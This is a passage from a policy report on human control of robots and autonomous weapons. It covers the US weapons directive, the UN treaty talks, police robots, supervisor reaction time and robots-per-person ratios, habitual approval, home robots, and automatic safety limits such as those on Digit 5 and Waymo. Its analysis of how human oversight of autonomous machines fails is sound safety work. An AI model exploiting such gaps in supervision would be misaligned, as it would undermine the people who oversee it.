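These exemptions do not cover an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, even if it is designed not to kill them. The directive therefore links the type of force to the amount of scrutiny the weapon gets beforehand. A senior official who approves the weapon does not approve each attack, so the person using it may have a much smaller role than L3 requires. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

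Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks. Before the drones arrive, the tanks scatter for cover. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now track down its tanks one by one. If they may, a semi-autonomous weapon has started to behave like an autonomous one mid-mission.

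Policy can also keep a weapon in a lower category than its technology would allow. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets themselves, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said the operator still had to decide whether to attack. New orders could remove that step without any change to the drone.

"Appropriate" human judgment has no formal definition. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations called the phrase deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason not to demand the same control for a missile interceptor as for an attack on people. But the vagueness also leaves critics with no fixed requirement to cite when they think a weapon has too little human control.

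The 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The next revision may change it. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary expressing concern that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

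The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Tan (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that the government had not published a new version by late September.

### A ban, a scale or a judgment?

Supporters of a ban want some uses of force to be off limits to autonomous weapons, however well the machines perform. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, seeks to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Such a rule is easy to state and does not require commanders to weigh many factors quickly. But it leaves some cases unclear, such as weapons that target tanks, which usually have people inside. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this problem by treating vehicles with people in them much like human targets.

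A sliding scale handles the differences between weapons better. It can allow Iron Dome while requiring a human to choose targets for the Harpy. But someone has to place every weapon on the scale, and the placement may become wrong if civilians arrive or the link to the operator fails. States also have an incentive to describe a weapon as defensive so that it requires less human control.

The American standard gives commanders the most discretion. It suits new weapons that nobody has classified yet, but it sets no minimum level of human control. Russia's V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence says was in use by February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A government could call that "appropriate" in some circumstances, and critics could not refute the claim from the standard's wording alone.

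The most workable rule seems to be a fixed minimum of human control for attacks on people and a level that varies for attacks on objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to this, since they never allow a weapon to attack people without a human decision about the target. The minimum would protect those with the most to lose from a mistake, and missile defences could still react faster than a person can approve each shot.

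### The UN talks

Governments have debated these options for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the member states asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group, produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

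The text lost several safeguards on the last day of the group's talks in September 2026. Tan, citing an investigation by *The Washington Post*, writes that US and Russian diplomats had requirements removed that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. They also removed a provision for humans to review military targets identified by AI before a strike. That provision resembled L3 and was one of the few places where the text described a specific human task. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the remaining text good enough to start negotiations.

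The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

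*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

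The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts can still propose a minimum level of human control, but they are not required to, and a single state could block such a proposal in 2028.

The lack of a treaty matters particularly for the sliding scale. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, states that cannot agree on an exception fall back on the strict default. Without a treaty there is no such default, so states that cannot agree each decide for themselves how much control their weapons need.

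### Police and security robots

Police work under tighter limits than soldiers. UN principles adopted in 1990 allow officers to use lethal force intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers who shoot someone often say they feared for their own lives. A person operating a robot from a safe distance cannot give that reason, so the threat must be to someone else.

In July 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive to a gunman who had killed five officers, then detonated it, killing him. It was the first known case of US police killing someone with a robot. Sending officers to arrest him would have put more lives at risk, which is the best argument for allowing remotely operated force.

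The Dallas robot had virtually no autonomy. People steered it, chose the target and set off the charge, so it would be in the direct control tier and at L1 on Sharkey's scale. Those who object to such killings object to the police being able to use this kind of force from a distance at all, since no tier requires more human control than this one.

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use robots to deliver lethal force in extreme cases, with authorisation from a senior officer. It reversed the decision a week later after protests. The board had to vote because a 2021 California law requires elected local bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, which includes remotely piloted vehicles. The law lets those bodies decide how much force the policy allows.

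The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, argues for a moratorium on both lethal and less-lethal robot force. A robot with pepper spray could end a stand-off that might otherwise end in gunfire, but police may use a weapon more often if it seems harmless and puts no officer in danger. An operator who sees the scene only through a camera may also mistake confusion or deafness for defiance. Pepper spray and electric shocks occasionally contribute to deaths, so "less-lethal" is a more accurate name than "non-lethal".

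The two sides disagree partly about what the robot would replace. People would probably be safer if it replaced a rifle, but might not be if it replaced another hour of negotiation. A trial could test this by recording what officers would otherwise have done, but a complete moratorium would prevent one. A narrower rule could allow a person to use a robot for less-lethal force only when someone's life is in danger, which would cover most of the cases supporters describe.

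Existing US laws mostly regulate the type of machine or weapon. Since 2018, federal law has prohibited arming drones with dangerous weapons unless the aviation regulator authorises it, but the law does not cover ground robots. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones, but not less-lethal ones.

Some less-lethal systems are already in use or on sale. In 2022, the Israeli army installed remotely controlled turrets in the occupied West Bank that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The Texas company Campus Guardian Angel offers schools drones whose remote pilots can fly them at an attacker or fire pepper rounds. Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced a similar plan in 2022 for drones with stun weapons, but paused it after most of its ethics board resigned.

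All of these rely on a person to decide when to fire. The turrets also use software to help track targets, and each such function takes over part of the operator's work. A law that bans only "autonomous" police weapons would not cover a system in which software finds and follows a person and an officer merely confirms the shot. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require a human to identify the person and judge the threat as well as pull the trigger.

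## What does each tier demand of operators and supervisors, and can people do it?

The rules and proposals described so far put a person in charge of a robot and mostly assume that the person can do the job. Someone who steers one slow robot from close by usually can. A supervisor who has to catch a sudden mistake, approve the same routine action all day or oversee a whole fleet from an office may not be able to, even if the rule assigns the duty clearly.

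The table describes the job of operators and supervisors at each control tier. "Rule" means an adopted law or standard contains the requirement for the machines named, even if it does not apply yet. "Proposal" means the requirement comes from a draft or a research paper. "Inferred" means it follows from the work or from the calculations below.

| Demand | Direct control | Live supervision | Approval of actions | Monitoring for exceptions | Review afterwards |
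|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to be | At the robot, holding an enabling device (rule, industrial robots) | Within sight (rule, drones); in the room for a lift (inferred) | Anywhere with a clear view of the proposed action (inferred) | Anywhere with a working connection (rule, EU mobile machinery) | Anywhere (inferred) |
| What to watch | The movement and anyone near it (inferred) | The whole task (rule, EU drones) | Each proposal and its target (proposal, weapons) | Alerts, with a full view of the machine available (rule, EU mobile machinery) | Logs and incident reports (proposal, LEA-1) |
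| What to decide | Every movement (rule, hand guiding) | When to stop or take over (rule, EU drones) | Whether the robot may act (proposal, weapons) | Whether to start, stop or send the machine to safety (rule, EU mobile machinery) | Whether to restrict future use (proposal, Yang and colleagues) |
| How fast to act | Several times a second (inferred) | Within about a second (inferred) | No fixed limit, if the robot can wait safely (inferred) | Before it stops being safe for the robot to wait (inferred) | Before the robot repeats a harmful task (inferred) |
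| Training | A pilot certificate (rule, US drones) | An online test (rule, most EU drone classes); how to finish the task by hand (inferred) | Enough to judge the proposal independently (inferred) | When to step in and when to wait (inferred) | How to find patterns in the records (inferred) |
| Robots per person | One (rule, US drones) | One while it is touching someone (inferred) | As many as the person can judge without rushing (inferred) | Several, by the formula below (inferred) | No fixed number (inferred) |

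None of the entries on response time comes from a rule, and the only rule on how many robots one person can supervise applies to drones. A care home that buys a robot therefore has to work out for itself how quickly staff must respond and how many robots each person can cover.

The tier greatly affects how much other work a carer can do. While the robot brings tea under monitoring, the carer can help someone in another room and respond if it sends an alert. During a lift under live supervision, the carer can do nothing else. If 12 residents each need two five-minute lifts a day, the lifts take two hours of a carer's time, so the robot would reduce the strain on the carer's back but save little time.

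*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay about software agents, describes similar jobs from the user's side. Its five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent. An operator makes the plans, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take control directly.

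The difference between a collaborator and a consultant matters more with a robot than with software. Being able only to pause a program loses some time, but a carer who can pause a lift and cannot lower the resident by hand leaves the resident stuck in the air. Anyone who supervises a lift must therefore be able to take over, as a collaborator can, even if the robot normally does all the work.

### What effective control requires

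*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control, because the person also needs information, authority, competence and time. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds similar basic requirements in the debate on autonomous weapons, including accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability.

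*Information* comes first because nobody can correct a problem they cannot see. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes a good control interface as one that lets people see the relevant part of an automated process, shows them what they could do about it, and makes each intervention easy to start, finish and sometimes undo.

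In one of Herrmann's examples, a self-parking car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree. The driver can take over without knowing why the car is doing this. But the driver should also be able to find out whether the car cannot recognise such places or has a dirty camera, because a dirty camera could affect everything else the car does. A carer faces a similar question when a robot pauses halfway through lifting a resident. If the robot has sensed that the resident is in pain, the carer should attend to the resident, but if a grip sensor has failed, the carer should get the resident down.

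Eide and Holt want certified robots to explain their actions afterwards, for instance by reporting that they changed route because an obstacle was in the way. This helps someone who reviews the records, but during a lift the carer has to judge the robot's intentions from its movements. Eide and Holt cite research by Van Otterdijk and colleagues which found that people often misread a robot's intentions, even in brief encounters.

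*Authority* means that the person may use the controls without asking permission or being penalised for it. Eide and Holt's limit on interventions could weaken this authority, because a care home that wants its robot to work with less supervision has a reason to discourage carers from stepping in. Carers have to decide whether to press stop before anyone knows whether it was necessary. Care homes could reduce the pressure on carers by having someone with no stake in the result classify the interventions.

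The condition Calvert calls *tracing* requires at least one person who can control the system and is also morally responsible for what it does. A night supervisor who signs for ten robots but can see only two of them does not meet this condition, because the supervisor is responsible for robots they cannot control.

*Competence* includes knowing the task as well as the machine. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the remote staff who advise its robotaxis must hold a driving licence, and the company checks their driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition. By the same logic, someone who has never moved a frail person should not supervise a robot that moves frail people.

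People's experience with the robot affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. In each tunnel the robot eventually got stuck, and participants could intervene once by giving it a new waypoint. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own.

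Patience is useful in a tunnel, where the worst outcome is a stuck robot. During a lift, stopping too late may injure someone, while stopping too early wastes only a few minutes, so training for care work should perhaps preserve some of the novice's caution. The experiment is also little help in understanding missed problems, because every run contained a failure and participants knew their job was to intervene. A carer may supervise hundreds of normal lifts before one goes wrong.

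Greater autonomy can make it harder for supervisors to stay skilled. Calvert describes a scale for surgical robots on which a human supervises both at level 2, where the robot carries out assigned tasks, and at level 4, where it performs the whole procedure. The surgeon at level 4 gets much less practice at the work they may suddenly have to take over.

### Reaction time and distance

The remaining condition is time. A worker who holds an enabling device may let go within half a second, but a supervisor has to notice a problem, decide what to do and reach for the stop. If that takes one second, a robot travels 25 cm at 250 mm/s, or 2 m at 2 m/s, before it begins to brake.

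Even the slow robot needs automatic protection against accidents that happen too quickly for a supervisor to prevent. If its gripper is 10 cm from a hand resting on a table, it reaches the hand in 0.4 seconds. A resident who slips out of the robot's arms falls half a metre in about 0.3 seconds.

A live supervisor can do more about problems that develop slowly or are visible in advance. A carer may notice that the robot has approached the wrong resident, that a sling is twisted or that the resident looks frightened. The best chance to prevent harm is often before the lift, so the robot should wait to lift until the carer is ready.

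Remote supervisors need more time because the network delays both the picture they see and the command they send back. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays ranging from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 for remote staff at seven US driverless-car companies.

The table adds three of the reported delays to a one-second reaction, on the assumption that the delay is the same in both directions.

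| Where the supervisor is | Total time | Distance at 250 mm/s | Distance at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the robot | 1.0 s | 25 cm | 2.0 m |
| Remote, 150 ms each way (Waymo's US staff) | 1.3 s | 33 cm | 2.6 m |
| Remote, 250 ms each way (Waymo's overseas staff) | 1.5 s | 38 cm | 3.0 m |
| Remote, 500 ms each way (May Mobility's worst case) | 2.0 s | 50 cm | 4.0 m |

The delay can differ greatly between the two directions. At Motional, another of the companies, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote assistant and 80 to return. An employer should therefore measure the full round trip and plan for the worst case, since an average doesn't show how slow the link can get.

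Most of these companies' remote staff only advise the car, which does its own steering and braking, so a half-second delay may do little harm. Delay matters more when a remote driver controls the car directly. Herrmann notes that a driver who parks by hand reassesses the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a half-second round trip, a remote driver could make as many as five corrections before seeing the effect of the first.

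Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. According to a 2019 study cited by the senator's office, remote driving may become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. A car going 10 miles per hour travels 1.3 m in that time. Tesla gave the office no delay figures. The office found no research or US federal standard that establishes what delay is dangerous for remote assistance, so each company in effect sets its own limit.

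Several companies design their cars to pull over if the connection fails or becomes too slow. A robot can't do the equivalent in the middle of lifting a resident, so it has to be able to hold the resident safely without instructions for longer than the worst delay.

### How many robots can one person cover?

One person can cover several robots if each works alone most of the time. The usual estimate of how many, called the *fan-out*, uses *neglect time* (how long a robot can work before it needs a person) and *interaction time* (how long the person then spends on it).

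robots per person = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works for ten minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes to handle, the formula gives 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. After helping one robot, the supervisor has just enough time to help the other five before the first needs help again.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the supervisor no time to rest or do anything else and assumes that the robots ask for help one after another. If the timing and length of requests vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that about seven requests in ten arrive while the supervisor is busy, and the average wait is almost three minutes. With three robots instead of six, about one request in three has to wait, and the average wait falls to about 45 seconds. If all six robots ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

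How much this matters depends on the robot's task. A robot delivering tea can wait ten minutes if it gets stuck in a corridor. But if a robot needs live supervision, its neglect time is zero, so the formula gives one robot per person.

Autonomy greatly affects how many robots the formula allows one person to supervise. In *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface*, 11 people each sent three robots to three destinations. One participant spent about 21 of 221 seconds giving instructions when the robots navigated by themselves, but 435 of 465 seconds when driving them by hand. At about seven seconds per robot, the formula would allow this person roughly 30 self-navigating robots, but the test involved only three and doesn't show that one person could safely supervise 30.

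Neglect time is also hard to know in advance. Developers often report the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, but Zhu and Cai warn that this figure does not show how long the system can safely be left unattended. A 50% success rate is far too low for a robot near people, and the tests mostly use tidier tasks than those in a care home.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. If every car were on the road and each request took a minute, the agents could handle one request from each car about every 43 minutes. Outsiders cannot check whether the cars ask for help more often than that, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff intervene.

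The formula fails badly when one event affects many machines. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion, and the company paused the service.

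Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking one another. Freeing them may have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The fan-out formula likewise assumes that robots don't get in each other's way.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces requests by giving the cars more freedom just when conditions are unusual. That is reasonable for dark signals, which the cars can already handle, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that requests permission before touching a resident. A fire alarm or a failed wireless network could affect every robot in a care home at once, while the staff are busy with the residents, so the robots need to be able to wait safely without an answer.

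Employers can also split supervision into two roles. *HELP* (2026) describes a system for training robots in which two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets them and can use a portable keyboard to flag one that needs help. The other takes over the flagged robots remotely. Each person does only one kind of work, which reduces the burden of switching between tasks. A care home could copy this with a carer on the ward and an operator elsewhere, though the ratio of six robots per person comes from a setting where a failed attempt mostly wastes time.

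Software such as Fleet-DAgger can help decide which robot gets attention first, by directing people to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. But *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) notes that the method assumes supervisors can switch between robots instantly and ignores network delays. A supervisor has to work out what the next robot was doing before helping it, and that time should be counted in the formula as interaction time.

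### What happens to attention

A supervisor who has other work may not notice that a robot needs help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to keep checking whether the robot had labelled objects correctly in its camera images.

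Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert if it had barely moved for 12 seconds. In the third, it used a policy trained on earlier missions to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be useful.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
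|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants found the work hardest when the robot sent no alerts and they had to keep checking on it themselves. They reported difficulty dividing their attention and said alerts helped most when they were busy with the images. Fewer, better-timed alerts worked best, which is encouraging for the monitoring tier, but more than a third of the learned alerts led to no useful help.

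The robot took 11 to 14 seconds on average to get going again after an alert, which includes both the person's response and the robot's own recovery. The difference between the two kinds of alert was not statistically significant. That delay is harmless when a robot is stuck behind a bush, but even 11 seconds is far too long when a care robot sends an alert because it is squeezing someone.

The learned policy would also need changes before use in care work. It sent fewer alerts when it predicted that a person would not help much, and it learned from how much ground the robot covered. A robot holding a resident must ask for help even if the last carer who answered made things worse.

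Supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce awareness of what is happening, according to earlier findings by Wong and Seet reported in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*. *Attune* (2026) is a tool that records the gaze of people watching several robots and collects their accounts of what drew their attention. It showed that gaze patterns vary from person to person, so a screen layout that suits one supervisor may lead another to miss something.

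Employers might try to detect inattention automatically. In a simulated task with two robots, one system used eye tracking and people's behaviour to estimate whether their awareness was high or low, and it was right 74% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time if both levels were equally common. A system that is wrong about one time in four could prompt a supervisor to look again, but it should not determine whether a robot may start a lift.

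A help request also interrupts whatever the person was doing. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a nursing robot sent each problem to either a remote operator at a screen or a local one wearing an augmented-reality headset. Whoever received it had to pause their main task. A carer might be helping another resident to the toilet, so the nearest person may not be the safest one to interrupt.

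### Trust and habitual approval

People can trust a robot too much or too little. Herrmann uses *over-trust* for trust that exceeds a system's reliability, which leads people to miss errors, and *under-trust* for the reverse, which makes them waste effort checking. If a supervisor has to intervene repeatedly, that is a sign that the robot needs replacing or changing. But a robot that almost never fails creates a different problem, since Wong and Seet found that greater automation may make supervisors complacent.

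In the Spot experiment, the learned alerts led to better results, but participants' trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three sessions. The tunnel study describes 2022 work in which Conlon and colleagues gave people robots' reports of their confidence in completing a task. Novices in particular ignored this information, so displaying a confidence score does not guarantee that a supervisor will take account of it.

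These experiments reveal little about how trust develops over time. A ten-minute session cannot show whether a carer still watches closely in the third month, after the robot has lifted the same residents hundreds of times without trouble.

The same limitation applies to approval by habit, which Sharkey feared with weapons and which is a danger with care robots too. Suppose a robot asks for approval 40 times in a shift and one proposal in 200 is wrong. The carer would meet a wrong proposal about once every five shifts, after some 199 correct ones, so on most days pressing "yes" every time would look like good judgement.

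Asking for approval less often would help, as long as the robot still asks about the actions most likely to hurt someone. The carer should also have to look at something specific, such as the resident's name or the position of a sling, before the robot accepts a "yes".

A person can also give a wrong approval because they have misunderstood the situation, and their answer can make the machine less safe. US investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The case does not show why the assistant made the mistake. All seven companies had assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

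### Robots at home

A private household has no staff to train as supervisors, and the person nearest the robot may be a child or a frail adult it is supposed to help.

Manufacturers have begun to fill this role with their own staff. Owners of 1X's NEO can schedule one of the company's operators to guide the robot through chores it does not know, according to The Robot Report. In this report's terms, the robot then moves from one of the more independent tiers to direct control by someone the household may never have met. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X had not specified which functions would work at launch without human help.

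Home robots still need a lot of help. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO requires a remote operator for most tasks. It also cites another company, Figure AI, whose robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before, with any attempt that needed a safety intervention counted as a failure.

A success rate like that limits how many homes one operator can cover. If each task took ten minutes and an operator spent five minutes on every failure, each robot would need help about once every 23 minutes of work. The formula would give about five robots per operator, without allowing for several needing help at once. Manufacturers will want each operator to cover more robots because operators are expensive. If robots improve enough, remote experts might approve exceptions instead of performing the work, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*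 predicts. Home robots would then have the same problem of people approving requests out of habit.

A scheduled operator also can't replace a supervisor, because a household that has booked help with the laundry for three o'clock has nobody watching the robot at noon. If the household relies on remote staff for safety, the manufacturer would have to promise a maximum response time and keep staff available whenever the robot can move.

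Remote staff can also see into the home. To protect privacy, 1X promises "no go" zones that the robot will not enter and the ability to blur people's faces. But blurring could hide signs of pain or fear that a remote operator needs to see. One option is to blur faces during chores and require the resident's consent to a clear picture before any physical help.

The household also needs to know when someone else is in control. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey on household robots, presented people with four options: a fully autonomous robot, one they teach, one controlled by an outside professional and one they control themselves. The professional could log in whenever the robot was on. In every option, the only way to turn the robot off was a switch on its body. A resident pinned against a wall might not be able to reach that switch, so a home robot also needs a stop control that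 the resident can wear or trigger by voice.

For tidying and laundry, remote staff and a working stop control may be enough, provided that the robot keeps its distance from people and waits safely when the connection drops. Lifting someone is different because a remote operator reacts late and cannot catch them. Eide and Holt require a live supervisor for this task, and the evidence on delay and attention suggests that the supervisor should be in the room. For a frail person who lives alone, a carer would have to visit for every lift, which removes much of the reason for buying the robot.

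## When do automatic limits protect people better than human control?

A person needs roughly a second to react, so a supervisor cannot stop a collision that has already begun. In the spring model behind the contact formula, the force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, or (π/2)√(μ/k). For the arm in the earlier worked example, the peak comes about 33 milliseconds after touching a chest and four milliseconds after touching a free hand. Falls take longer but still leave little time to react. A stiff humanoid 1.63 m tall that has already tilted five degrees hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. Cutting its power with a stop button would only remove its ability to catch itself.

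The main objection to tying force to human control is that automatic limits may protect people better. If people get hurt mostly through impacts and falls, the protection has to be in the robot's body, joint controllers and sensors, because nothing else acts in time. A rule that adds a supervisor as the force rises would then cost a great deal and prevent few injuries. It could even add risk, because a live supervisor often stands within reach of the robot, which puts an extra person near the strongest machines. An employer who has paid for supervision may also feel safe enough to skip better padding or sensors, and may blame the supervisor for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

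The objection applies only to accidents, since with weapons a person still has to decide whether to attack at all.

### The layers of automatic protection

Padding, flexible joints and light limbs soften a blow without needing power or software. The contact formula permits a speed proportional to 1/√k, where k is the combined stiffness of robot and flesh, so padding that halves k lets the robot move about 40% faster for the same peak force. However, a soft arm is less precise and may sag under a heavy load.

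The next layer is in the joints, where controllers limit each motor's torque, or twisting force. A joint limited to 50 newton-metres can press with at most 100 N at a point half a metre away, but with up to 200 N at a quarter of a metre. The controller therefore has to account for the arm's posture. A torque limit restricts how hard the motors push but doesn't limit the momentum of an arm that is already moving, so the robot also needs a speed limit.

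Separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as someone approaches, can prevent contact if the sensors detect the person, but cameras may miss a resident's hand between the robot's arm and the mattress. The Italian company Generative Bionics covers its humanoid, Gene.01, with a skin that senses force, pressure, proximity, contact and temperature, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

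A robot that balances also needs a safe way to stop. In a *category 1 stop*, the motors lose power only after the robot has come to rest. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes how this lets a two-legged robot stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the same robot has a separate safety controller that meets performance level d. Robot cells need that level by default for a protective stop.

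The last layer is posture. If a 70 kg humanoid sits down and lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.4 m, the energy it could release in a fall drops from about 600 J to 270 J. That is still over 100 times the energy with which the arm in the worked example hits a chest. More importantly, a robot resting on a wide base does not have to balance, so it is unlikely to fall and its power can be cut safely.

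### A humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics, a US company, makes Digit, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, the first version it designed to work near people without barriers. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In a promotional video, it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). This movement has a mechanical use, although both headlines present it as a display of emotion.

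The robot has to start sitting down early enough to finish before an approaching person reaches it. If sitting takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time, and a corner may hide them until they are closer than that. A robot that is carrying something also needs somewhere to put it. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), and a box of that weight dropped from one metre lands with about 225 J of energy.

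The company's own account of its earlier robots supports much of the objection. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, published before the launch, explains that the third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. They later moved the controller on board and added the category 1 stop. The remote stop, which relied on a human command, was the weakest of these protections.

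However, the same account gives less support to the idea that automatic protection is enough. Even after these changes, Agility Robotics judged the robot unsafe around people and kept it behind barriers. It also gave customers' staff a control pendant so they could intervene. For Digit 5, it is adding a safety pendant from FORT Robotics and sensing that extends beyond the robot itself, according to Koetsier's (2026) *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*.

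Agility calls its goal *cooperative safety*, meaning that the robot shares a space with people "at a safe distance". This is a much narrower claim than safe contact. Having the robot sit down when someone approaches suits a warehouse, but a care robot has to hold people to do its work.

The evidence for Digit 5, which ships in 2027, is also thin so far. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but the earlier models had to work behind barriers. Those hours are therefore weak evidence of how well a robot protects people who walk up to it. The article adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

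Digit 5 also relies on AI to detect people, so its fastest protection depends on software that can fail in unfamiliar conditions and, unlike a padded arm, needs monitoring. Agility Robotics acknowledges that such models can fail, and says makers should measure how often they do and keep monitoring them after deployment in case their performance drifts.

### What driverless cars show

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no driver aboard, and the company's remote staff advise the cars instead of steering them. A two-tonne car travelling at 25 miles per hour has about 125,000 J of kinetic energy, around 200 times what the 70 kg humanoid releases when it topples. If energy alone determined the control tier, every car would need someone at the wheel.

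Waymo claims that, over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, they had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven cars, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

These are Waymo's own figures, from cities where it chose to operate. Still, a gap that large is strong evidence that direct human control is not always the safest tier, even for a machine that can easily kill someone. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers, not with the same cars under an attentive supervisor.

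The evidence on the other side comes from freeways, where a car at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

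On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction covers the company's permits for passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

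Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones. It later resumed the rides. After the November order, it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, and pointed out that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

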